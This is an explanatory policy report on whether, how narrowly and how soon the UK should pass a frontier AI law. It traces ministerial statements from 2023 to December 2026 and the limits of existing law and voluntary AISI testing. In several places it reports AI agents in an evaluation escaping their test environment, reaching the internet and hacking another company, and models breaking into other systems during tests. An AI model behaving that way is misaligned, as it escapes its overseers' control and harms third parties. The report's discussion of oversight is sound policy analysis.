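# Whether the UK should legislate on AI development, how narrowly and how soon

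## What ministers would be deciding

The UK has no law specifically governing how companies develop the most capable AI. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, indicated to MPs that countries should agree on common principles before the UK brings in a dedicated AI bill. His government has no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

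Ministers would be deciding three questions, and people who argue about "an AI bill" are often answering different ones. The first is whether to legislate at all, which depends on how well existing law and voluntary arrangements work. The second is how narrowly to legislate, meaning which companies the law covers and what it requires of them. The third is how soon to legislate, which includes both when a bill goes to Parliament and when its rules take effect.

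Someone can answer one of these questions without settling the others. A minister could favour a demanding law and still want to wait for other countries, while a backbencher who wants a law this year might settle for very little. In his reply, Burnham put an international agreement first and left open what, if anything, Parliament should pass afterwards. Seven weeks earlier the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, had promised to "legislate wherever necessary". With that phrase he accepted legislation in principle, without specifying where or when the government thinks it is necessary.

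### From the laboratory to everyday use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can write, program and analyse rather than do one fixed job. Few companies make frontier models. Burnham spoke to the heads of two of these companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, on the weekend before he faced MPs, and planned to speak to the head of a third, OpenAI. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today, so a statute needs a measurable threshold, such as the computing power used to train a model or the company's revenue, to determine which companies it covers.

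A law could apply to an AI model's development, its deployment or its everyday use. Development is everything a company does to a model before outsiders use it, including using it in-house. Anthropic had trained and tested its Mythos model before announcing it in spring 2026. According to a claim quoted by the law firm Wiggin, Mythos could find security flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". Deployment is making a model available to customers or the public, or putting it to work in a service. Anthropic deployed Mythos on a small scale, holding it back from general release and offering it to a select group. The group included the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Everyday use would begin if, for example, a software company in that group had its engineers run Mythos over their own code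 each week to find and fix flaws. The software company would then choose what the model worked on, rather than Anthropic.

Who can prevent harm depends on the stage an AI model has reached. During development, only Anthropic could have made Mythos safer or stopped work on it. At deployment, Anthropic chose who got access. In everyday use, much of the responsibility passes to the user. Business Quarter notes that existing British data protection, equality, consumer and sector-specific rules continue to apply to businesses that use AI.

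Elizabeth Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, writes that risks can arise at any point from development to use. One of her examples is an internal evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) escaped their testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. A law that applied only when a model was released would not have covered that test, nor would it cover a company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reports that Burnham read MPs a passage from a letter AISI had sent him, which said that companies are already using AI in this way.

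### Two meanings of "narrow"

In November 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that the government had no plans for an AI bill. It had asked for a "tightly-focussed" one that summer. *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* describes the committee's proposal as a short law to update existing regulators' powers and make them pay "due regard" to a set of AI principles. Although short, the bill would have affected firms throughout the economy, because those regulators supervise them. In June 2024 Labour's election manifesto, quoted by Rough, promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. That wording limited the number of companies covered but left open how much the law would require of them.

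A law's coverage and its duties are separate choices. Coverage is which companies, models or uses the law applies to, and duties are what it requires of those it covers. A law can have narrow coverage but broad duties, or the reverse.

Recent proposals differ in how many companies they would cover and how much they would demand of them. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, said in September 2026 that countries should be able to agree on mandatory testing of frontier models without "going too far with new compliance requirements", according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Such testing would place a fairly light burden on a small group of companies. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) backs an international prohibition on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more intellectually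 capable than humans. If Parliament made such a ban British law, very few companies would be able to break it, but those few could no longer legally pursue a goal central to their business. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), whose members are MPs and peers, wants a comprehensive law with obligations proportionate to risk.

| | Light duties | Heavy duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Few companies** | Frontier developers must submit new models for testing, with little further paperwork. Jones's suggestion comes close. | Frontier developers may not pursue superintelligence, the ban that LabourList carried; or they need permission before they train or release a model. |
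| **Many companies** | Existing regulators must take AI principles into account when they supervise firms in their own sectors, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee proposed in 2023. | Any company that builds or uses a high-risk system must meet set standards and answer to a regulator that can punish it. The JCHR's plan would come nearest for risky systems, with less for the rest. |

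The row and the column matter to different companies. A start-up that builds a booking tool on somebody else's model cares mostly about the row, because a law in the upper row would not apply to it. The column matters more to OpenAI or Anthropic, which almost any frontier law would cover. So a minister who promises business a "narrow" law may reassure thousands of small firms without telling the largest developers what they would face.

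### How Parliament makes a law

A government usually announces its plans for legislation in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the opening of each parliamentary session. Sessions normally last about a year, though some run longer. Mentioning a bill in the speech signals that ministers intend to find time for it, but does not oblige them to introduce it. In July 2024 the King said that his government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to TechRadar's *New UK Government unveils bills for AI, Cybersecurity and Resilience*. Rough writes that the government had not introduced this legislation by October 2026.

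Most important laws start as government bills, which a minister presents to either House. Members debate the principle, then go through the text clause by clause, and may change it at several points before a final vote. The other House repeats the process, and the two must agree on the same wording. A bill that is unfinished when the session ends falls, unless Parliament has agreed to carry it over into the next. The government controls most of the timetable in the Commons and normally has a majority there, so its bills usually pass, but not always quickly. LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing* reported that the Crime and Policing Act took 14 months to become law, from its introduction in the Commons in late February 2025 to the end of April 2026.

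An MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill. Parliament gives these bills little time, and few become law without government support, but they do put an idea on record in legal form. Lord Holmes used one to propose a single AI regulator, a model that the government still rejects, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

Another route is to amend a bill already before Parliament. The obvious candidate in the autumn of 2026 was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on the security of essential services, then in the House of Lords. Mondaq counted 64 government amendments to it and another 48 from Lord Holmes. A further three, from Lord Tarassenko, concerned statutory powers for AISI, meaning powers under an Act of Parliament that apply even to companies that do not consent. Amending a bill avoids the wait for a new one, but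 the amendment must be relevant to the bill, and the Commons can remove Lords amendments that ministers dislike.

Ministers can also make secondary legislation, which sets detailed rules under a power in an existing Act. Parliament may have to approve these rules, or may have a chance to reject them, but it can almost never alter them. This makes secondary legislation faster than a new Act, but it gets less scrutiny. The Crime and Policing Act, for example, allows ministers to amend the Online Safety Act 2023 to deal with AI systems that produce potentially illegal content. Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative frontbencher, called this "the mother of all Henry VIII powers". A Henry VIII power lets ministers change an Act without a new bill. According to Rough, ministers had not used the power in the Crime and Policing Act by mid-October 2026.

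A bill becomes an Act when it receives royal assent, the monarch's formal approval. Its provisions take effect only at commencement, on a date that the Act fixes or ministers choose later, and different parts can start on different days. The gap between royal assent and commencement can be long if a regulator has to hire staff or write guidance first. So even if ministers keep a promise to pass a law by a certain date, the Act might not bind any developer until a year or more later.

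### What a select committee can do

Much of the pressure for an AI law has come from select committees, cross-party groups of parliamentarians who examine a department or a subject. They take evidence, question ministers and publish recommendations. By convention the government must reply to these, normally within two months, but it does not have to accept them. A committee cannot pass a law or order a minister to introduce one.

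In a typical exchange, the JCHR called for comprehensive legislation in September 2026, and the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (BIST Committee), which Liam Byrne chairs, published a report on AI safety in mid-November, so the government's reply would usually be due in January 2027.

Committees can also question people directly, with mixed success. The BIST Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October, where it planned to ask, among other things, whether the law should require independent safety testing. It had more trouble with AISI, which is part of the government. Under its earlier name, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to press for a meeting it had first requested almost two months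 before.

Burnham gave his answer of 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other select committees (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). MPs can hold a prime minister politically to what he says there, but his words have no legal force.

### Who holds the subject in government

Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 and immediately broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI. Responsibility for AI strategy and for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, supported by a prime ministerial adviser. In November Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, according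 to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He would therefore be closely involved in any decision to legislate.

Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, attends Cabinet and works in two departments. The government's page on him, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists AI strategy and AISI under his Cabinet Office portfolio, and "AI policy", data infrastructure and the adoption of AI across the economy under his portfolio at the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, had reported in July that AI policy was going to the Cabinet Office. It is therefore unclear which department would draft a frontier AI bill, although Narayan would answer for it in either case. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport with the rest of cyber policy, so ministers would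 be working through a third department if they put AI rules into that bill.

AISI supplies most of the government's technical knowledge of frontier models. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between the then Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its main job is to test new models for dangerous capabilities, before and after release. Narayan says it has over a hundred technical experts. The Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, reported that AISI's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which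 implies that AISI has about $80 million.

AISI is not a regulator, and it sees a model only if the developer agrees to show it. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI in 2026. But AISI does have the Prime Minister's attention. The central warning in Burnham's evidence to MPs on 30 November came from a letter AISI had sent him the day before, and he has asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

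The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defending their systems and helps them when attackers get in. It hears about what people have done with AI models, whereas AISI studies what the models could do. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

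## How the government's position changed, 2023 to December 2026

Since 2023, Conservative and Labour ministers have said that the UK will or may need a law on AI, but neither party's government has introduced one. Ministers have also changed their minds about what such a law should cover, and have given several reasons for waiting.

### The Conservatives wait, 2023 to 2024

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper on regulating AI. Ministers gave existing regulators shared principles, such as safety, transparency and fairness, to apply in their own fields, rather than proposing a new regulator. They expected to back these principles with a legal duty later. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted a bill containing that duty straight away, but the King's Speech of November 2023 did not include such a bill.

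A week after the Bletchley summit, the Science Secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained to MPs why the government was not rushing to legislate on AI. According to The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*, her main argument was that a law would take about a year and the next set of models would arrive within six months, so ministers had done better to agree with the companies on testing before release. She said "Absolutely we will have to eventually legislate", but that the government needed to understand the risks properly first.

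Greg Clark, a former Conservative business secretary, warned Donelan that other countries would set the rules and that a law was now unlikely before the general election. Labour's Matt Rodda complained that the King's Speech included a bill on London's pedicabs but none on frontier AI. The election came in July 2024, so a bill that needed a full year would have fallen with the old Parliament. Donelan had called the testing agreement the start of the process, but three years later the UK still relied on voluntary testing.

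Ministers responded to the white paper consultation in February 2024 and again left the principles without legal force. But they accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding requirements. They said they would legislate once they understood the risks better, but set no date. The debate was shifting from regulators across the whole economy to a few developers, and Labour continued it from that point.

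### Labour's promise and the King's Speeches

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised to make AI safe by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes this promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and wants Burnham to keep it. The promise is still the firmest commitment either party has made, because the rules would be compulsory.

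A month later Labour was in office and the language had softened. In the King's Speech, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", not that it would introduce regulation. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece from March 2026 by a campaigner for a cross-economy AI law, quotes the rest of the sentence, which says the legislation would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". This line only stated an intention. The government's list of bills for the session did not include an AI bill, although some headlines at the time announced one.

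That session lasted almost two years, and the next King's Speech was due in May 2026. Two months beforehand, Computer Weekly's contributor saw no sign that it would include an AI bill, and it seems not to have included one. On 4 June Lord Holmes asked the government in the House of Lords for its view of the case for a cross-sector bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and in September Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that a dedicated bill had "yet to materialise". On this evidence, none of the speeches of 2023, 2024 and 2026 announced an AI bill, though the 2024 speech came closest. The 2026 speech set out Keir Starmer's legislative programme. Burnham took office after it and has not yet had a programme of his own.

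### The narrow bill that grew and disappeared

Between the speeches, ministers had a particular bill in mind. They indicated that a draft would be ready by the end of 2024, according to Computer Weekly, but none appeared.

By June 2025, Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, had postponed a narrow AI bill and planned to introduce a "comprehensive" one in the next parliamentary session, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report. The postponed bill covered large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. Mediafax reported that the government delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and to avoid deterring AI investors. The report attributed neither reason to a named minister, so these reasons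 are less well supported than Kyle's stated plan.

Kyle's larger bill was also going to cover copyright. The government was then in a dispute with musicians including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush, who objected to a plan to let companies train AI on protected work unless the owner opted out. Peers had voted to make AI companies declare whether they used such work. Kyle offered economic and technical assessments and a cross-party group of parliamentarians. Moving copyright into the AI bill may have helped with the dispute, but it tied a testing requirement for a handful of developers to a disagreement with the whole creative sector. The next parliamentary session opened without either version of the bill.

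Meanwhile, ministers had started to point to existing law. In November 2025 an MP asked about a duty of candour, which would require developers and users of AI systems to disclose any biases they found in their algorithms or training data, much as medicine makers must disclose problems. Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that "a range of existing rules already apply to AI systems", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He listed data protection, competition, equality and sectoral rules, and added that the government was helping regulators to promote responsible use.

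He took the same position with the JCHR on 25 February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti told him that several witnesses thought it best to manage risk "upstream", while developers are designing and building a system, and asked how the UK did this. Narayan replied, according to the UK Parliament transcript, that the government regulates better when it can talk about particular harms, and that developers are already subject to existing law, such as privacy law. This is an argument for dealing with harms one at a time, through whichever body already handles them. The manifesto had instead singled out companies by the power of their models, whatever harm those models might do.

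Labour never formally withdrew the manifesto promise, though. A few weeks after Narayan's appearance, a Computer Weekly contributor noted that the government had itself indicated it would need new Acts on frontier AI, copyright, AI chatbots and the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for trying out AI products under relaxed rules. Ministers had still not published a consultation they had trailed the previous autumn. So in spring 2026 the government accepted that frontier AI needed legislation, while its minister was telling a committee that existing law already covered developers.

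### A new Prime Minister and a conditional promise

When Burnham entered Downing Street in July 2026, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* LBC reported that he later told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, and was now extremely relieved he had done so.

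In early August the minister, Narayan, told Reuters that the government would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* described his comments as among the clearest signs yet that ministers were prepared to legislate. They were clearer than his answers of the previous winter because he named a condition. But he did not explain how anyone would know that the condition had been met, and he talked about safe outcomes rather than committing to a particular mechanism. Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems or behaved unexpectedly during tests, but Narayan evidently did not think those incidents were enough on their own to justify legislation.

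The change of Prime Minister did not bring a bill any closer at first either. Mondaq's September survey found no progress under Burnham and reported that the government had recently rejected a "kill switch", meaning a way to turn off an AI model in an emergency. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the JCHR, had introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence, with a second reading set for 13 November, but the government had not backed it.

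### September 2026: keeping options open

The official wording changed in mid-September 2026. The winter before, when MPs and peers asked about new duties, Narayan had pointed them to the rules already in force. In September, an unnamed government spokesperson said in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient." The spokesperson did not say that the framework was already inadequate, or that a new law would be the remedy if it became so.

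On 16 September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST Committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was "happy to confirm" that he had not sent a letter on AI regulation to his Cabinet colleagues the week before. Byrne had presumably asked about one. Such a letter would have mattered because ministers normally start by writing to colleagues when they want the rest of the government to agree to a new policy, including a bill. Narayan's denial covers only a letter sent that week and does not rule out other preparations.

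He had published an article in the Times. He enclosed a copy with his reply and told Byrne that it set out "the Government's approach to AI regulation", which gave the column the status of a policy statement. He also promised to go on examining how institutions and the regulatory framework needed to respond, and to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That range would include both a law on frontier development and no new action.

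On 22 September Burnham made his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that he wanted the UK to be an "honest broker" and to help countries agree "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He said elected governments had to take the fundamental decisions about the technology. Nation.Cymru reported that at home he had described his aim as a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing the benefits of AI without further guardrails, and that he wanted to assure Donald Trump of this. Trump had told the same assembly a few hours before Burnham's speech that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control".

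More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, had already backed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. It called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Burnham did not sign it, though he said his G20 plan would bring together such initiatives. His reasons may have been diplomatic, since the United States had not signed either. But signing would have been a simple way to show, without a bill, that he favoured compulsory testing.

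LBC's report of the speech also contains the strongest suggestion from these weeks that the government was considering legislation. It said that UK officials had told AI companies the country expected "full visibility" over new models, and that developers had been threatened with legislation to ensure this. LBC did not say who made the threat or which companies received it, and no minister has repeated it in public. If the account is right, the government was using the prospect of a law to get developers to show it their models. Ministers can do that for a long time without drafting a law, if the companies believe them.

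### Narayan's October speech

In the following weeks, Narayan was asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning. He said the risks had grown and countries had to build their defences because testing was not enough (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). A few days later, he was looking for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", and thought Westminster had too much of the latter (PoliticsHome, 2026, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*). On 8 October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

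On 12 October Narayan gave the speech at Imperial College London in which he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He had just said that the government would use every power at its disposal. He then added that "we won't look to law alone", and listed scientific expertise, technical capability and institutions as the other things Britain could draw on.

He had led up to this with a story about factories. Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as new laws. That is fair, and AISI is far better staffed than the first inspectorate was. But the factory inspectors had Acts of Parliament to enforce, and AISI has none. The comparison therefore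 supports giving AISI an Act at least as well as it supports waiting.

Narayan also told developers, "if you can’t adequately control the risks, do not release the system". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes this alongside a response from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Polo pointed to the verbs in the government's announcement, which said ministers would "consider" stronger protections, "explore" changes to the cyber bill and "look at" the reporting of near misses. She found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The cyber bill changes were the most concrete item. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that they would cover serious incidents, near misses and "loss-of-control" risks, with many details still to come.

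Polo's criticism also applies to the sentence about legislation. "Wherever necessary" leaves the government to decide what is necessary, and Narayan offered no test for deciding. In August he had at least linked legislation to the failure of the voluntary system.

### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

Burnham's evidence to the Liaison Committee on 30 November was the most detailed statement on AI he had made as Prime Minister. He told MPs that he had taken considerable advice beforehand and wanted them to treat the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". According to the transcript Byrne published, he said that comments from several sources had been "pointing to a change in our posture". He cited AISI's warning that capabilities could outpace human oversight, the rise in AI-assisted cyber-attacks, and his talks with the heads of AI companies, some of whom thought governments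 needed to intervene.

He then put forward four principles for other countries to consider:

- Humans keep control at every level, can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
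- Developers build AI for good purposes and keep it away from bad actors.

Parliament could turn some of these principles into law without much difficulty, since statutes commonly include provisions such as a duty to report incidents and a right for independent experts to inspect a developer. Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's recent report. But Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", and everything he wanted from companies in the meantime was voluntary. 10 Downing Street said in its announcement that he had asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and was offering AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models.

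Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked Burnham whether the companies would really accept the principles. Burnham replied that he was drawing on direct conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that even they were becoming worried about the pace and the lack of guardrails. An executive can want rules for the industry and still resist a particular disclosure.

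When asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham put international principles first, according to Business Quarter, which paraphrases his answer without quoting it. He pointed out that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already provides ways to add regulatory requirements, but acknowledged that it does not fully address the wider challenges of AI. He also accepted that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the G20 summit of November 2027 because the technology was moving so fast, but he did not say whether these would include a British law.

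In its announcement the same day, Downing Street promised to pass the cyber bill and did not mention an AI bill. That evening the government also published Burnham's two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

### Have ministers moved from "whether" to "how"?

The day's events could give the impression that ministers have decided to legislate and are now discussing only what form a law should take. Comparing their position with the one they held in the summer gives some idea of how far they have moved.

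| | August 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | Ministers would consider binding rules if voluntary safeguards failed. | The world is at a "tipping point". Countries should agree principles before the UK passes an AI law. |
| **Institutions** | An AI minister attends Cabinet, and there is a taskforce at the centre of government. | The Prime Minister also chairs a Cabinet committee on AI. |
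| **Commitments** | No AI bill and no timetable. | An international agreement by November 2027, if the G20 is willing, and £500 million for testing, cyber defence and protecting public services. No AI bill and no timetable. |

The government's wording changed most on the danger of AI. In September Burnham warned against doom-mongering, but by the end of November he was telling MPs that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". The government's wording on whether existing rules were adequate hardly changed. In a Reuters report from the morning of his evidence, carried in Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), he acknowledged that the existing approach "might not always be sufficient", almost word for word what the spokesperson had said ten weeks earlier.

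The condition for a law also changed, though not clearly in a way that would bring one sooner. Donelan wanted to understand the risks first. In August, Narayan would have waited for voluntary safeguards to fail, which could happen at any time. Burnham wants countries to agree on principles first, but his target date for that is a year away, and meeting it depends on governments he does not control. The Associated Press reported his evidence alongside Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

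The Cabinet committee is the more solid change. Such committees settle policy between departments, and their decisions bind the whole government. Three departments share responsibility for AI and cyber policy, so ministers would need somewhere to agree on a frontier bill. A Prime Minister chairing the committee can also get a decision that a minister of state cannot. But Burnham gave the committee two purposes, to unlock the opportunities of AI and to manage it safely, and he has not said that it will work on a bill.

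The Financial Times wrote that the week "marked a significant shift" for a Prime Minister who had come to office with domestic priorities, and that he had promised to take personal charge of the country's defence against the risks. This describes a shift in his attention to the subject, which has plainly grown. Andrew McDonald of Politico, also quoted in The Week, gave a less flattering explanation, which was that Downing Street felt it had to "show that it has a grip on the issue" after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

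Ministers said nothing more definite about a law in the days that followed. On 3 December Narayan was in Delhi, discussing technical standards and common principles that the UK could develop with India, according to ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. The next day LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on human-centred AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the principles, which came out of a meeting the King had convened in Scotland. They create no legal duty for the companies or the government.

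No named minister has said that the government has decided to legislate and is now working out how. The best evidence that it has is Burnham's answer to the Liaison Committee, in which he talked as if a British law would follow once countries had agreed, but a paraphrase of that answer is too little evidence to support the conclusion. If ministers are discussing the form of a law in private, it would not be the first time, since Kyle had already got as far as choosing between a narrow bill and a comprehensive one in June 2025.

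## Whether voluntary testing and existing law are enough

The case for relying on existing law and voluntary testing instead of passing a new Act is that existing law already covers the harms, developers cooperate with AISI without being forced, and a new law would reduce growth and investment.

How much each premise matters depends on the others. If existing law dealt with every serious harm, it would hardly matter whether developers cooperated with AISI. Where existing law has gaps, cooperation has to fill them. If cooperation is unreliable too, only a large economic cost of legislating would justify leaving the gaps open.

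### Which laws apply to developers

The existing rules Narayan listed for parliamentarians all apply to AI, but several mainly bind whoever uses a system rather than the company that trained its model.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it does about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| **Data protection** | The developer, when it trains on personal data, and the user, when it puts personal data into the system | Controls what happens to people's data, whatever the model can do |
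| **Competition and copyright** | The developer, like any other company | Limits how it treats rivals and uses protected work |
| **Online Safety Act 2023** | Companies that run search services or sites where people share content, so a developer only if it runs one | Deals with illegal and harmful content |
| **Equality Act 2010** | Employers, service providers and public bodies, so usually the user | Applies once someone treats a person unfairly with the system's help |
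| **Consumer law** | Whoever sells to the public, so a developer only if it sells direct | Applies from the sale onwards |
| **Rules for medicine, finance and other sectors** | Mostly the firm that supplies the regulated product or service | Applies when a firm puts the model to work in that sector |
| **Computer Misuse Act 1990** | A person who knowingly gains unauthorised access to a computer | Suits a human attacker better than an agent acting against its instructions |

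Of existing laws, data protection law gives a regulator the most power over an AI developer, because companies train language models on huge amounts of web text, some of it about identifiable people. But a developer could fully obey that law and still produce a model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers.

Equality law makes it hard to bring a claim against the developer of a discriminatory AI model. Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool marks down older people. A rejected applicant can bring a claim against the employer but would struggle to bring one against the company that trained the underlying model, even though only that company can retrain it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy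 their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risk.

On the other side, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the problems AI poses for privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. This is good evidence about data protection, which the office knows well and where the law does bind developers, but it is little evidence about other dangers. The committee also questioned Ofcom, which regulates online services, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, but neither is responsible for judging whether an unreleased model is safe. According to Mondaq's summary, the committee found that regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or prevent a release that poses unacceptable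 risks.

The government replied to the JCHR on 20 November 2026, six days after the two-month deadline, and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments". It has joined other organisations in writing to Burnham and Narayan about what they call a continued failure to regulate. Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, has accused the government of lacking urgency. He argued that in a field moving this fast, waiting to see what happens means noticing the growing risks late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, a Turkish news report.

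Ministers have a point about specialist regulators. A financial regulator understands lending better than a new AI body would, and it already has powers over banks that use AI to decide who gets a loan. Most of the harms the JCHR describes also come from organisations using AI on people, such as employers flagging workers for discipline without good reason, or prisons profiling inmates in ways that fall hardest on Black and minority ethnic people. A regulator or court can ask the organisation to justify what it did, provided the person affected finds out. But no British regulator specialises in what a developer does before anyone else has used the model. The first premise is therefore fairly strong for harms in everyday use and weak for development, where the government relies on AISI.

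### What developers let AISI do

The voluntary agreements give AISI access to models before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI tests them in ways an ordinary customer could not, for example by switching off some of a model's safety filters to find out what it could do for someone who had bypassed them.

The agreements have given the government early warning of real dangers. AISI measures progress partly by the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete on its own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that AISI had found this length doubling every eight months. It also reported that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Over two years, tasks become eight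 times longer if their length doubles every eight months, and about 28 times longer if it doubles every five.

In the spring AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and reported an "unprecedented" ability to carry out attacks, in the words of Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI stressed that it had run the tests in controlled conditions and had given the model explicit instructions and access, so the results do not show how the model would do against a well-defended target in the real world. The government still responded with an open letter to businesses, urging boards to make cybersecurity a priority. Ministers could give that warning because Anthropic had let AISI test the model, which counts in favour of the voluntary system.

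But the companies decide what AISI sees and whether to act on its findings. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a company that cooperates can still release a model before AISI has seen it, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when AISI disagrees with it about a model's safety. Access was already a problem in 2024, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Developers had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit only months earlier, and the MPs wanted the next government to name any that had refused.

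On the third item, a disagreement over safety, the public has to rely on the companies' own judgement. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers told the BIST Committee in autumn 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But they set different safety thresholds, and each decides whether its own systems meet them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from speaking up.

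Companies sometimes choose to slow down. On the day Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make it safer, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. But Anthropic chose how long the delay would last, and no British official could have ordered it or could stop the company from ending it early.

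### The interruption of September and October 2026

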